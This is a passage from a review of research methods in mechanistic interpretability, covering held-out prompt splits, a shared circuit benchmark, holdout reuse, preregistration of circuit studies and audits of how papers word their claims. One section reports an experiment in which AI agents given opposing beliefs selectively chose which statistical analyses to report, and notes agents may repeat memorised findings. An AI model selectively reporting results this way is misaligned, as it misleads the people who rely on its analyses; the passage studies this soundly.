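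Comparing against a random network cannot show that the real task was too narrow, though. GPT-2 small has a mechanism for ordinary IOI prompts and will beat a random network on them every time. The paper's simpler proposal for this problem is to make the input distribution part of the claim, so that a researcher explains a network together with a distribution of inputs. A circuit for GPT-2 small on 15 IOI templates and a circuit for GPT-2 small on all sentences with an indirect object then explain different things, even if their edges are identical.

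The paper admits that researchers can still choose a convenient distribution when they have to declare it, but readers can then see the choice and treat it as an assumption. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, so a researcher still looking for a suitable task would not have to meet these standards until making a claim about it.

### A shared benchmark

In Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, someone other than the researcher chooses the prompts. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because interpretability researchers had studied them heavily, and the other two because they had studied them less. They worried that a field that keeps returning to the same tasks may be getting better only at those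 tasks.

Each task has a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for adjusting the method, a public test set, and a private test set. Entrants never see the private prompts, but upload their circuits for the organisers' system to score. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places among the four sets, with no overlap. The test sets therefore contain unseen templates as well as unseen names, which makes them much more demanding than a random split.

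The organisers also fixed the counterfactual for each prompt. In the IOI circuit track, a third name replaces the second mention of the subject, so "John gave a drink to" can become "Bob gave a drink to". To avoid depending on one circuit size, they scored circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model. One of their two measures is the area between the faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1. Lower is better, and faithfulness above 1 also counts as error. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 0.03 and random circuits scored 0.75.

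This is encouraging because the templates were new. But the area is measured on an even scale from 0% to 100% of edges, so circuits with more than a fifth of the edges determine 80% of the score. Circuits with under 5% of the edges are closer to the ones researchers try to explain, but they determine only 5% of the score, so a method could do badly at those sizes and still score well.

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a competition on the benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, several of which improved slightly on the organisers' own results. One team resampled the training prompts and discarded edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others. Another team averaged the edge scores from several search methods.

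The results also show why fixed tasks are useful. A method that traces whole paths through the model scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, tying for the best result. On the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG and 0.72 for random circuits. In a paper that tested only GPT-2 small, this method would have looked as good as any other.

The benchmark fixes the prompts, counterfactuals, metric and circuit sizes, but entrants choose which combinations of task and model to enter, and no team entered all of them. Arad and colleagues suggest that limited computing power may explain the gaps. That is plausible, but readers can't tell whether a team couldn't compute a missing result or chose not to submit it.

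The organisers' own choices also narrow the benchmark. They require every IOI name to be a single token in all four models, and they evaluate a model on a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right. Four tasks that the organisers picked can't show how often language models have clean circuits. The benchmark scores only how well a circuit reproduces the model, so an entrant could find an IOI circuit that scores very well and be completely wrong about what its heads do.

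### Using the same held-out set repeatedly

A held-out set gradually stops being an independent test if researchers keep adjusting their work in response to its scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *The reusable holdout*. They generated 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could predict new labels better than chance. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the held-out set, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was about 63% accurate on the held-out set of 10,000 examples, although its true accuracy was 50%.

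If an analyst fixes k questions in advance and answers them with n held-out examples, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each question can depend on earlier answers, the error can grow as √(k / n). For 100 questions and 10,000 examples, these come to about 0.02 and 0.10. Dwork and colleagues propose giving the analyst access to the held-out data only through an algorithm. It returns the training score if that roughly matches the held-out score, and otherwise returns the held-out score with random noise added, so the analyst learns less about the held-out examples.

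In practice, reuse may do much less harm. Researchers had tested image-recognition models on the same public images for years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old images were at least as large on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test set, the newer models should have lost their advantage.

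Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. On ImageNet, they varied how many annotators had to agree with a label for an image to be selected. Average accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test set under one rule and about 2 points higher under another. Years of reusing the original test set had done little damage, but a small change in how they selected images moved accuracy by about 14 points.

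Circuit research resembles image recognition with respect to individual prompts. A person who checks a few dozen circuits against 1,000 prompts cannot overfit to them much, and can generate another 1,000 for the final test. But an automated search that used the held-out prompts to decide which of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges to keep would be doing much the same as the simulated analyst.

Templates are also easier to overfit than prompts, because people have to write them and studies have few of them. In the example with five held-out templates, the standard error was about 0.07. A researcher who tried ten equally good circuits on those templates and reported the best would overstate its faithfulness by about 1.54 × 0.07 = 0.11, or less if the circuits were similar. Recht and colleagues' results illustrate a larger worry, which is that even a test set nobody has overfitted measures performance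 only on what its creators chose to include.

### A split for an IOI-like study

In a study of a task like IOI, researchers could start with 60 templates and 160 names and divide both at random before they search for any circuit. Ideally, several people write the templates, including someone who doesn't know what mechanism the team expects. One possible division follows.

| Set | Contents | Prompts | Use |
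|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 20 templates, 60 names | 2,000 | As often as needed |
| Development | 10 other templates, 40 other names | 1,000 | To choose between circuits, with a count of the checks |
| New fillings | The 20 discovery templates, the 60 remaining names | 1,000 | Once |
| Unseen templates | 20 other templates, the same 60 names | 1,000 | Once |
| Variants | Five changes to the task, 200 prompts each | 1,000 | Once |
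| Natural text | Passages found by a search and checked by hand | 200 | Once |
| Reserve | The last 10 templates | 500 | Only if the circuit changes after the tests |

The prompt variants could reverse the order of the names, mention the correct name twice, add a third person, replace the names with letters, and put an unrelated sentence in the middle. The team should also choose the counterfactual at the start. Replacing the second mention of the subject with a third name works for both natural text and templates.

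During discovery, the team can narrow the prompts as much as it likes, as long as it doesn't touch the test sets. If it drops a third of the discovery templates, it should later report two scores on the unseen templates, one for all 20 and one for those that meet the new restriction. It should keep the prompts the model gets wrong.

After choosing a circuit, the team runs the four tests in the order of the table, without changing anything between tests. Each test includes only the circuit's edges, and the team reports a score for every template and variant. For comparison, it also scores random circuits of the same size and a new circuit found on prompts of the tested kind. If the original circuit scores low and the new one does no better, the low score probably comes from the search method or the size limit rather than from the narrow prompts.

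Suppose the circuit scores 0.92 on the discovery prompts, 0.90 on new fillings, 0.78 on unseen templates and 0.45 on the variants. The drop of 0.02 between the discovery prompts and the new fillings is the inflation that could have been detected with a random split. Given the variation assumed earlier, the gap of 0.12 between old and new templates has a standard error of about 0.05, so it is probably real. The team could then fairly describe its circuit as one for sentences like those in its templates and list the variants on which it fails.

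If the team repairs the circuit instead, the test sets become development data, and a fresh test would have to use the reserve templates and newly written variants. Generating the prompts takes almost no effort, so most of the work in this design is writing 60 sentences that differ in more than their nouns.

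## What preregistration could fix in advance

A held-out split only works if the researchers leave the test prompts alone until the end, and readers of the finished paper usually can't tell whether they did. With preregistration, researchers deposit a dated public record of their hypotheses, data and analysis before they see the results, so anyone can later compare the paper with the plan. Preregistration has long been required for clinical trials. Vaccaro notes that ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry launched in 2000, now holds over half a million entries, and that OSF Registries, which many psychologists use, holds more than 100,000.

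A registered report adds peer review of the plan to preregistration. The journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so it can't reject the study because the outcome was dull.

### The record in other fields

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but 44% of the registered reports. The researchers think a plausible reason is that registered reports have less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both. Psychologists may also choose this format for hypotheses they doubt, such as a surprising finding they want to replicate, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

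Preregistration without early peer review has a weaker record. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias. Many registrations had no analysis plan, or one too vague to restrict what researchers did after collecting the data. Trials with detailed plans showed signs of less p-hacking and less publication bias, but careful researchers may be more likely to write such plans, so this doesn't prove that the plans made the difference.

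Researchers also often depart from their plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers followed their plans completely. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that about half of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis. Willroth and Atherton (2024) point out that researchers have many legitimate reasons to change a plan, but that readers can only distinguish planned from unplanned work if researchers report the changes.

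This suggests that a vague registration would achieve little in circuit research. A plan such as "We will find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by activation patching" leaves open the templates, the ablation, the metric and the size of the circuit, which researchers could still combine in hundreds of ways.

### Registered studies in interpretability

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, small recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and update an internal state at each step. The mechanism under study involved dimensions of that state that don't vary with the input.

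In the prediction stage, the researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism and registers the test before generating the test data. On 300 fresh networks, Bugaud's prediction had an AUROC of 0.97, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 97% of the time. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of its positive predictions were right, and it found 92.0% of the positive cases. Bugaud then intervened on the mechanism by editing the networks' weights, and this caused the expected break in all 393 cases. In the validation stage, the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale, with the settings frozen.

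Bugaud started with 15 candidate hypotheses and rejected 13 of them against thresholds set in advance. Readers therefore know how many explanations failed, which most circuit papers don't report. The method is harder to apply to language models because it tests claims about a population of networks. Anyone can train 300 more small networks, but there is only one GPT-2 small, so a study of its circuits has to use fresh prompts instead of new networks.

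*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) comes closer to registering a narrowed circuit task. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads three pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later has to continue "B" with "blue". The original protocol required the model to prefer the right word to the other two on 95% of prompts. It did so on 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped before looking at any attention patterns or ablation results.

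Erramilli's revised protocol kept only prompts on which the model chose the right word out of three and made it at least four times as probable as the other two on average. About 85% of 3,072 new prompts met these conditions and passed some technical checks. This rule narrowed the task, but Erramilli set it before looking for the heads involved, reported how many prompts it removed, and limited the claim to the prompts that passed. Erramilli also reported that, on the unfiltered prompts, the right word was the model's actual next token only 24.45% of the time.

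In the same paper, Erramilli tested a method for choosing which heads to ablate on eight new IOI templates, but GPT-2 small got only 86.7% of the prompts right, below the 90% minimum set in advance. Erramilli kept all the prompts, reported the failed check, and ran the next test on eight standard templates, where the model got 97.7% right. The method beat its main rival in both tests, so the change of templates probably doesn't account for the result. But without the record of the earlier attempt, readers would not have known that the templates had changed.

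Erramilli recorded the protocols for the Qwen task in a private commit, a saved version of the project's files, and says that this is not an independent preregistration. Outsiders can't inspect a private commit when it is made, so they have to trust its date. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of how language models reason rather than of their circuits, used OSF Registries instead. Its registration includes a foreknowledge statement disclosing that one model's accuracy on two benchmarks was already known. Such a statement seems well worth copying, because circuit researchers will rarely start with no knowledge of a model.

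Several other interpretability studies from 2026 report predictions that failed:

- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a geometric property of the features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down activations, finds in Google's Gemma model. The result went in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. The plan and its one revision are in a public version history.
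- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on which rules survive a language model's training, marks every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It had also specified results that would refute its hypotheses, and two of the seven that applied occurred.
- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares how different models represent the same things, lists the outcome of every registered prediction. Most of its frozen files are public, but ten are not yet available.

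These published failures are reassuring because researchers who adjust their hypotheses to fit the results would have few failures to report. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, adds that a claim "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form" if it misses a threshold set in advance. Narrowing a task after a bad result can be this kind of re-scoping.

In a 2023 forum post, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, Mini and Grietzer took a less formal approach, asking readers to predict what they would find inside a network trained to reach cheese in a maze. One question was whether simple classifiers could recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy from activations about halfway through the network. The team had recorded their own predictions throughout the project, and Turner promised to share the results whatever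 they were. But they posted the questions after finishing the first phase of experiments, so the post tested readers' foresight without restricting the team's analysis.

Such cases are still rare. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, observe that AI research venues don't require preregistration, and that the 2020 and 2021 workshops on it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, attracted few submissions. Most of the examples above date from 2026, and none is a publicly registered search for a new circuit in a language model. Mahale preregistered the specification curve for IOI, but that study compared existing search methods on a familiar task.

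### What a circuit study could register

A researcher can't predict what a particular head does before finding it, so circuit studies seem to need two registrations, one before the search and one between the search and the final tests. Vaccaro recommends a similar staged design for experiments on AI agents, provided that the researchers write down in advance the rules for moving between stages.

Before the search, the team can register the task distribution (including the probability of each template), any exclusions, the ablation, the metric, the rule for choosing the circuit's size, and the held-out sets. It can also register how much data it will use, so that it can't keep adding prompts until the score looks good. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) suggests using a pilot to estimate how much testing a claim about a mechanism will need, then registering that amount with the claim.

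After the search, the team can register the circuit and the role it expects each head to play. Each role should include a numerical prediction, because a label alone is hard to refute. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Whether that refutes the label depends on how often a previous-token head should do this, and nobody seems to have specified that beforehand.

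The team also needs a rule for narrowing. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) specifies that when a registered criterion fails, the researchers suspend the claim and run a fixed set of diagnostic tests. If the tests justify a different estimand, the researchers set new thresholds before collecting the data to test against them. They followed this procedure once and reported the original failure. A circuit team could likewise treat a narrower task as a new claim that needs new evidence.

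### A sample registration

The following registration is for a study like IOI, using the division into 60 templates and 160 names from the previous section. The numbers are illustrative.

| When | Item | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Question | Which edges lead GPT-2 small to prefer the indirect object to the subject? |
| | Foreknowledge | The team has read the published IOI studies and tried 40 prompts by hand. It has not run any patching on these templates. |
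| | Task distribution | The 60 attached templates, equally weighted, with names drawn at random from the attached list. |
| | Exclusions | Names longer than one token. Prompts that the model gets wrong stay in. |
| | Ablation and metric | Edge ablation, with values from prompts in which a third name replaces the second mention of the subject. Faithfulness uses the mean logit difference. |
| | Size | EAP-IG circuits with 1%, 2% and 5% of edges. The team keeps the smallest one that scores 0.90 to 1.10 on the development set, or the 5% circuit if none does. |
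| | Narrowing | Allowed only during discovery, for reasons that someone could check without seeing a circuit. The team logs each restriction, its reason, and the scores before and after. Test sets keep the excluded kinds of prompt. |
| Before the tests | Circuit | The attached list of edges. |
| | Head roles | For each proposed name mover, the name it attends to is among its five highest-scoring output tokens on at least 80% of prompts from unseen templates. |
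| | Variants | The circuit will score 0.80 to 1.20 with the names reversed, but above 1.20 when the right name appears twice. |
| | Failure | The main claim fails if the score on all 20 unseen templates is outside 0.80 to 1.20. A failed head role or variant prediction counts against that prediction only. |
| After a failure | Next step | The team reports the failure. Any narrower claim is exploratory until it passes a new registered test on the reserve templates. |

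The threshold for failure should account for the amount of data. With 20 unseen templates, 1,000 prompts and the variation assumed in the previous section, the standard error is about 0.037. A circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.90 would score below 0.80 less than 1% of the time, and one with a true faithfulness of 0.70 would score above 0.80 just as rarely. The test can't reliably classify a circuit whose true faithfulness is close to 0.80.

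The rule for narrowing still requires judgement, because people may disagree about which reasons are good. But a questionable reason does less damage if readers can see it and the score on the templates the team dropped.

### Exploring first and registering afterwards

One objection to preregistration is that researchers can't plan for surprises. For example, a strict plan might have discouraged the IOI team from investigating the unexpected backup heads. Vaccaro agrees that science benefits from such surprises but replies that preregistration only requires researchers to label exploration as exploration. They can then test the surprising result in a registered follow-up. In the sample registration, the team can look at anything during discovery.

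Low-cost experiments pose a harder problem for preregistration. Vaccaro quotes economists who write that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when it is so easy to search for a good result. Researchers widely endorse registering meta-analyses, which also reuse existing data at little cost.

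*Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* examined 100 registered meta-analyses and found that every one departed from its plan. The median number of departures was nine, and the median number of undisclosed departures was eight. The plans typically covered only 13 of 23 important decisions. Registering research that is easy to run may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that researchers follow the plan.

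A team could also run the whole circuit study, keep the version that worked, and register it as if they hadn't run it yet. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and must confirm that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but a public record makes lying riskier. Registration probably helps honest researchers more, because they have to count their attempts before they forget them.

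Circuit researchers could register a program that generates the test prompts and take its random seed from a public lottery draw the following week, so that nobody could have tried the circuit on those exact prompts beforehand. This would keep the team from choosing a sample that happened to inflate the score, but a team that already knew which templates suited its circuit would still do well. To test for that, someone outside the team could write new prompt variants after the team registers the circuit.

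### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, are concerned with researchers who use language models to label data and adjust the prompt until they get the labels they want. They propose that a researcher finalise the method on current models, register it with a precise description of which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

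They tried this with 20 models and 11 set-ups on two tasks where they knew the right answer. One task was to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and they assumed none were. The other was to say which of two days' food had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the food diaries. In their own preregistered test, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared. The median wait for a new model would have been 10.3 days.

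Some of this success comes from a low threshold. In the food task, choosing the later day for 53 of 100 pairs counted as a false finding. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false findings would disappear on the next model even if every model were guessing. New food diaries might have removed many of them just as well. Still, the protocol prevents researchers from secretly testing the next model in advance, because nobody has released it yet.

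Thomas and colleagues don't propose or test applying the protocol to circuits. A team could register its templates, search method and predicted roles, such as "a few late heads will copy the right name", and then look for those roles in the next suitable model. The model would need downloadable weights so that researchers could ablate its components. The original study used commercial models that researchers accessed online, so a circuits team could wait longer for a suitable one.

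A failure would also be harder to interpret, because the circuit in GPT-2 small could still be correct even if the next model identifies indirect objects in a different way. The protocol is therefore better suited to general claims about how language models do a task than to claims about one model. It is also no better at exposing narrow prompts than any other test on a new model.

### Representative tasks and abandoned ones

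Researchers can faithfully follow a clear, detailed registered plan and still test only a tiny part of the behaviour named in its title. If the sample registration listed only sentences about shops and gifts, nothing in the procedure would reveal that the selection was too narrow. Vaccaro accepts a similar objection about experiments on AI agents, where any one combination of model, prompt and settings is somewhat arbitrary. Vaccaro suggests registering a range of combinations and a rule for summarising them, such as taking the average or the worst case.

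For circuits, the lowest score across variants of a task seems more useful than the average. A team could register ten variants and promise to report the lowest score, which would stop it from quietly dropping a variant that failed. Someone still has to choose the ten, and preregistration only makes that choice public before the results are known.

Preregistration could help more with selection across studies. Suppose again that researchers examine 50 behaviours and find clean circuits for five. If they register all 50 before they start searching, readers can find the other 45 even if no paper mentions them. But this works only if teams register behaviours before they know which ones look promising, and they currently have little reason to. A journal that accepted circuit studies as registered reports would give them a reason, because they could then publish the untidy results too.

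### Analyses run by AI agents

AI agents make it much easier to try many analyses. Miao and colleagues assigned agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each of the 160 agents fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and selected one to report. The two sides' results were almost the same in the first round, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which analysis to report. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the reports, so ordinary peer review would probably miss this kind of selection.

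Fixing the estimand in advance left a gap similar to the one in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, so a registration that specifies only the estimand would leave agents enough freedom to reach opposite conclusions.

Agents can also record everything they try, which people rarely do. Miao and colleagues could see where the two sides diverged because they had the code, results and stated reasons for every model. Haklay and colleagues could likewise count the tool calls their agent made when studying circuits. They gave the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six published circuits and had it work out what each one does. It wrote its own prompts, ran experiments and revised its hypotheses, making 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each component it analysed.

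However, such an agent's guesses shouldn't count as independent predictions, because the model may have memorised the published findings. Haklay and colleagues found evidence of this for at least one of the tasks. An agent that predicts that a head in GPT-2 small copies names may be repeating the IOI paper.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the agent must write down the result it expects before each causal test of a component's role, which works like a small preregistration. But if the test contradicts the hypothesis, the agent generates another, and a wrong hypothesis may eventually pass by luck. If each wrong hypothesis had a 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass about 65% of the time. The agent should report how many hypotheses it rejected before the one it kept, and test the one it kept on new prompts.

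Complete logs are useful only if someone can read them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the decisions from a large collection of AI-run analyses and groups the alternatives. The tool also flags *silent decisions*, which appear in the code but not in the write-up. Balaji and colleagues prefer this to a fixed checklist because about a third of the 1,120 items recovered in the earlier study by Bertran and colleagues did not fit the prepared categories. A registration form for circuit studies would probably miss some important choices too, so teams that use agents should publish the code and prompts from every run along with the completed form.

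## What interpretability papers report about their choices

Few circuit researchers register their plans, so readers mostly depend on what the finished paper discloses. In 2026, two teams audited how researchers support and word their claims in interpretability papers, but neither looked at how the researchers chose their prompts. No published audit seems to have counted how often circuit researchers disclose the tasks, templates or prompts they dropped, so the evidence has to come from individual papers, peer reviews and attempts to rerun other people's code.

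### Unstated assumptions

If patching a head changes the model's answer, this supports a claim about the model's mechanism only under certain conditions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these identification assumptions, a term from econometrics, and list three for activation patching: the chosen components must account for every route by which the behaviour arises, patching must not switch on a parallel route that is normally dormant, and the metric must capture the behaviour of interest. The IOI circuit's backup heads show that the second assumption can fail.

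Lin and Liu coded ten interpretability papers on four questions. The ten include the IOI study and Conmy and colleagues' paper on ACDC.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | None did both. Two made an explicit claim without a basis, and eight implied one. |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a section on them. Six discussed them partly and four not at all. |
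| Did the researchers run a test that could refute an assumption? | None did. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis. |
| Do they treat a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions? | Five did, three partly did, and two did not. |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both mainly critiques of existing methods.

Anyone can check whether a paper has a section on assumptions, but Lin and Liu seem harsh in judging whether papers tested their assumptions. They give the IOI study no credit for a test that could refute an assumption, yet Wang and colleagues directly tested whether the circuit is complete by searching for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model diverge. Lin and Liu also say that Wang's team patched 10 attention heads, although the circuit has 26. Only one person coded the ten papers, and Lin and Liu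 picked them deliberately rather than at random, so the counts can't show how common these omissions are.

In an extension to 30 papers, two people coded each paper independently, and neither found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. This adds very little evidence, because such a section would be in the main text, and the coders saw only the title, abstract, type of method, venue and year.

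The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.52 for tests, 0.43 for treating scores as causal support, and 0.26 for stated assumptions. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as treating a score as causal support, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement on assumptions strengthens their case, because it suggests that papers don't state assumptions clearly. But it could also mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little to judge.

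Lin and Liu want conferences to require authors to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate. For narrowing, the bigger weakness is that a team could meet all five requirements without mentioning that it had dropped half of its templates.

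### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *Position* for short, compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers claims that an activation goes together with a behaviour, and the middle rung covers claims that changing the activation changes the behaviour. The top rung covers claims about what would have happened on the same prompt if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues also put claims of necessity or uniqueness there. Activation patching provides evidence for middle-rung claims, but the phrase "the circuit for indirect object identification" can suggest that there is only one such circuit, which is a top-rung claim.

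They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and could score 185. Of those, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The 16 papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of any type, 64%, compared with 35% for seven applied papers. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the mismatch.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and coded the claims. People defined the rungs and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers, and 84% of those claims needed no correction. Seven AI models then recoded all the claims. Their agreement on the rung of a claim was 0.56 on a scale similar to kappa, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance for substantial agreement. One of the seven was Claude Opus 4.5 again, this time working from a fixed prompt. It found a gap in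 41.9% of claims, compared with 53.5% the first time, so changing how the same model was run moved the main result by almost 12 percentage points.

Wording is also hard to judge fairly. "The circuit" may mean only the circuit that the team found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on such conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also coded hedged claims as if the hedge were absent. Their coding rules put "encodes", one of the most common verbs, on the top rung, but a checklist in the same appendix lists "X encodes Y" as an example of a lowest-rung claim. By the checklist's standard, a study that only measured a correlation could use "encodes" without a gap.

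Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One paper they use to illustrate overly strong wording reports results that several groups have replicated. The rate measures how easily a reader could take a claim to mean more than the method supports, and this seems to happen often in circuit papers.

The gap rate also misses most of the effects of narrowing. "Ablating these heads makes the model worse at indirect object identification" is a middle-rung claim with middle-rung evidence, whether the team used 50 templates or one. Joshi and colleagues mention generalising from a single set of prompts as a common pattern, but their ladder has no rung for it. Their checklist is more useful here because authors use it to state what they varied, such as templates, random seeds and kinds of ablation, and what the finding applies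 to "and not beyond". The sample answer to the second item is English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Honest answers to both items would reveal most changes of estimand, but they wouldn't show what else the team had tried.

### What recent circuit papers disclose

The table shows what researchers disclosed about their choices in six papers from 2025 and 2026. The papers aren't representative, because most of them are about the reliability of circuits, which gave the researchers more reason than usual to report such details.

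| Paper | Prompts | Fresh prompts, repeats or checks | Exclusions and failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Individual prompts | Validation experiments after choosing the cases | Insight for about a quarter of prompts tried |
| Mueller and colleagues | 43 IOI templates | Different templates and names for search and testing | Models below 75% accuracy on a task left out |
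| Rai and colleagues | 32 variants of four tasks | 600 prompts for each search, 200 new ones for each test, and a margin for chance | All pairs of variants, including those that failed to transfer |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | One layout for the copying task | Three searches for each model and condition | Three of ten control models that did not learn both rules |
| *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | The standard IOI dataset | Repeated searches with heads visited in different orders | Prompts the model got wrong removed |
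| Erramilli | Eight new IOI templates, then eight standard ones | Minimum accuracy set in advance | The failed accuracy check on the new templates |

These researchers disclose a fair amount about which prompts they kept and how they tested their results, but they less often report how many tasks they abandoned. Gao and colleagues come close by reporting an average over all 20 of their tasks, but they may have dropped other tasks before settling on those 20.

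The figure from Lindsey and colleagues is the most useful disclosure of this kind. They put it near the start of a paper about their successes, so readers see it before the examples. They also finished labeling and grouping the model's features before they measured the effects of changing them, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. In the rhyming example, they report expecting the model to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line, but they found planning instead. They published interactive versions of their graphs so readers can see what the simplified diagrams leave out.

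There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for later Claude models. It would also help to know how many prompts the 25% figure is based on. If 25 of 100 prompts gave satisfying insight, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 35%, but if 5 of 20 did, it would run from about 9% to 49%.

### What reviewers asked of the IOI paper

Wang and colleagues published the IOI study at ICLR in 2023. An earlier version defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary". According to a researcher who helped answer the reviews, a critical reviewer pointed out that the experiments measured only whether the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". A model can do this and still give "the" a higher logit than either name. The team then clarified the definition.

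The same reviewer questioned the use of an average logit difference. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 2 higher than the model's on one prompt and 2 lower on the next. The averages match, but the mean absolute error is 2. The IOI circuit scores poorly when researchers measure the error on each prompt this way.

In its summary of the reviews, the conference also asked Wang and colleagues to provide a "stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and to justify their claims or tone them down. In the published abstract, they write that their three tests support the explanation but "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding".

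These were good criticisms, and they made the paper more accurate. But they did not reveal why the team chose its 15 templates, or that it had changed its ablation prompts. Reviewers can challenge what they can read, such as a definition, but have no way to ask about an earlier dataset unless the researchers mention it.

### What conference checklists require

Some conferences make authors fill in a checklist about their methods. Trott includes the NeurIPS checklist, under which authors should give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also explain how they calculated the error bars, what assumptions they made, and which source of variation the bars capture, such as the train/test split or random initialization.

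A circuit study can meet this requirement and still make its result look more certain than it is. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts from five templates, the standard error was 0.069 when it included the variation between templates. With only the variation between prompts, it is 0.5 / √1,000, or about 0.016. The team can report the smaller figure, state correctly that it reflects the random choice of prompts, and tick "yes". Only a careful reader will notice that the error bar would be about four times as wide if it also covered sentences with a different structure.

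The NeurIPS checklist has no item for how many tasks or sets of prompts the researchers tried. The closest is its item on computing power, under which authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for instance because of preliminary or failed runs. This makes sense for training a large model, but a search for a circuit in GPT-2 small takes so little computing power that readers can learn almost nothing about abandoned work from the disclosure.

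ACL, a leading conference on language processing, sometimes posts the completed checklist beside the paper, as it did for *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). This seems worthwhile because readers can then compare the answers with the paper. A question about dropped tasks and prompts would add one line to the checklist.

### Reviewing papers after publication

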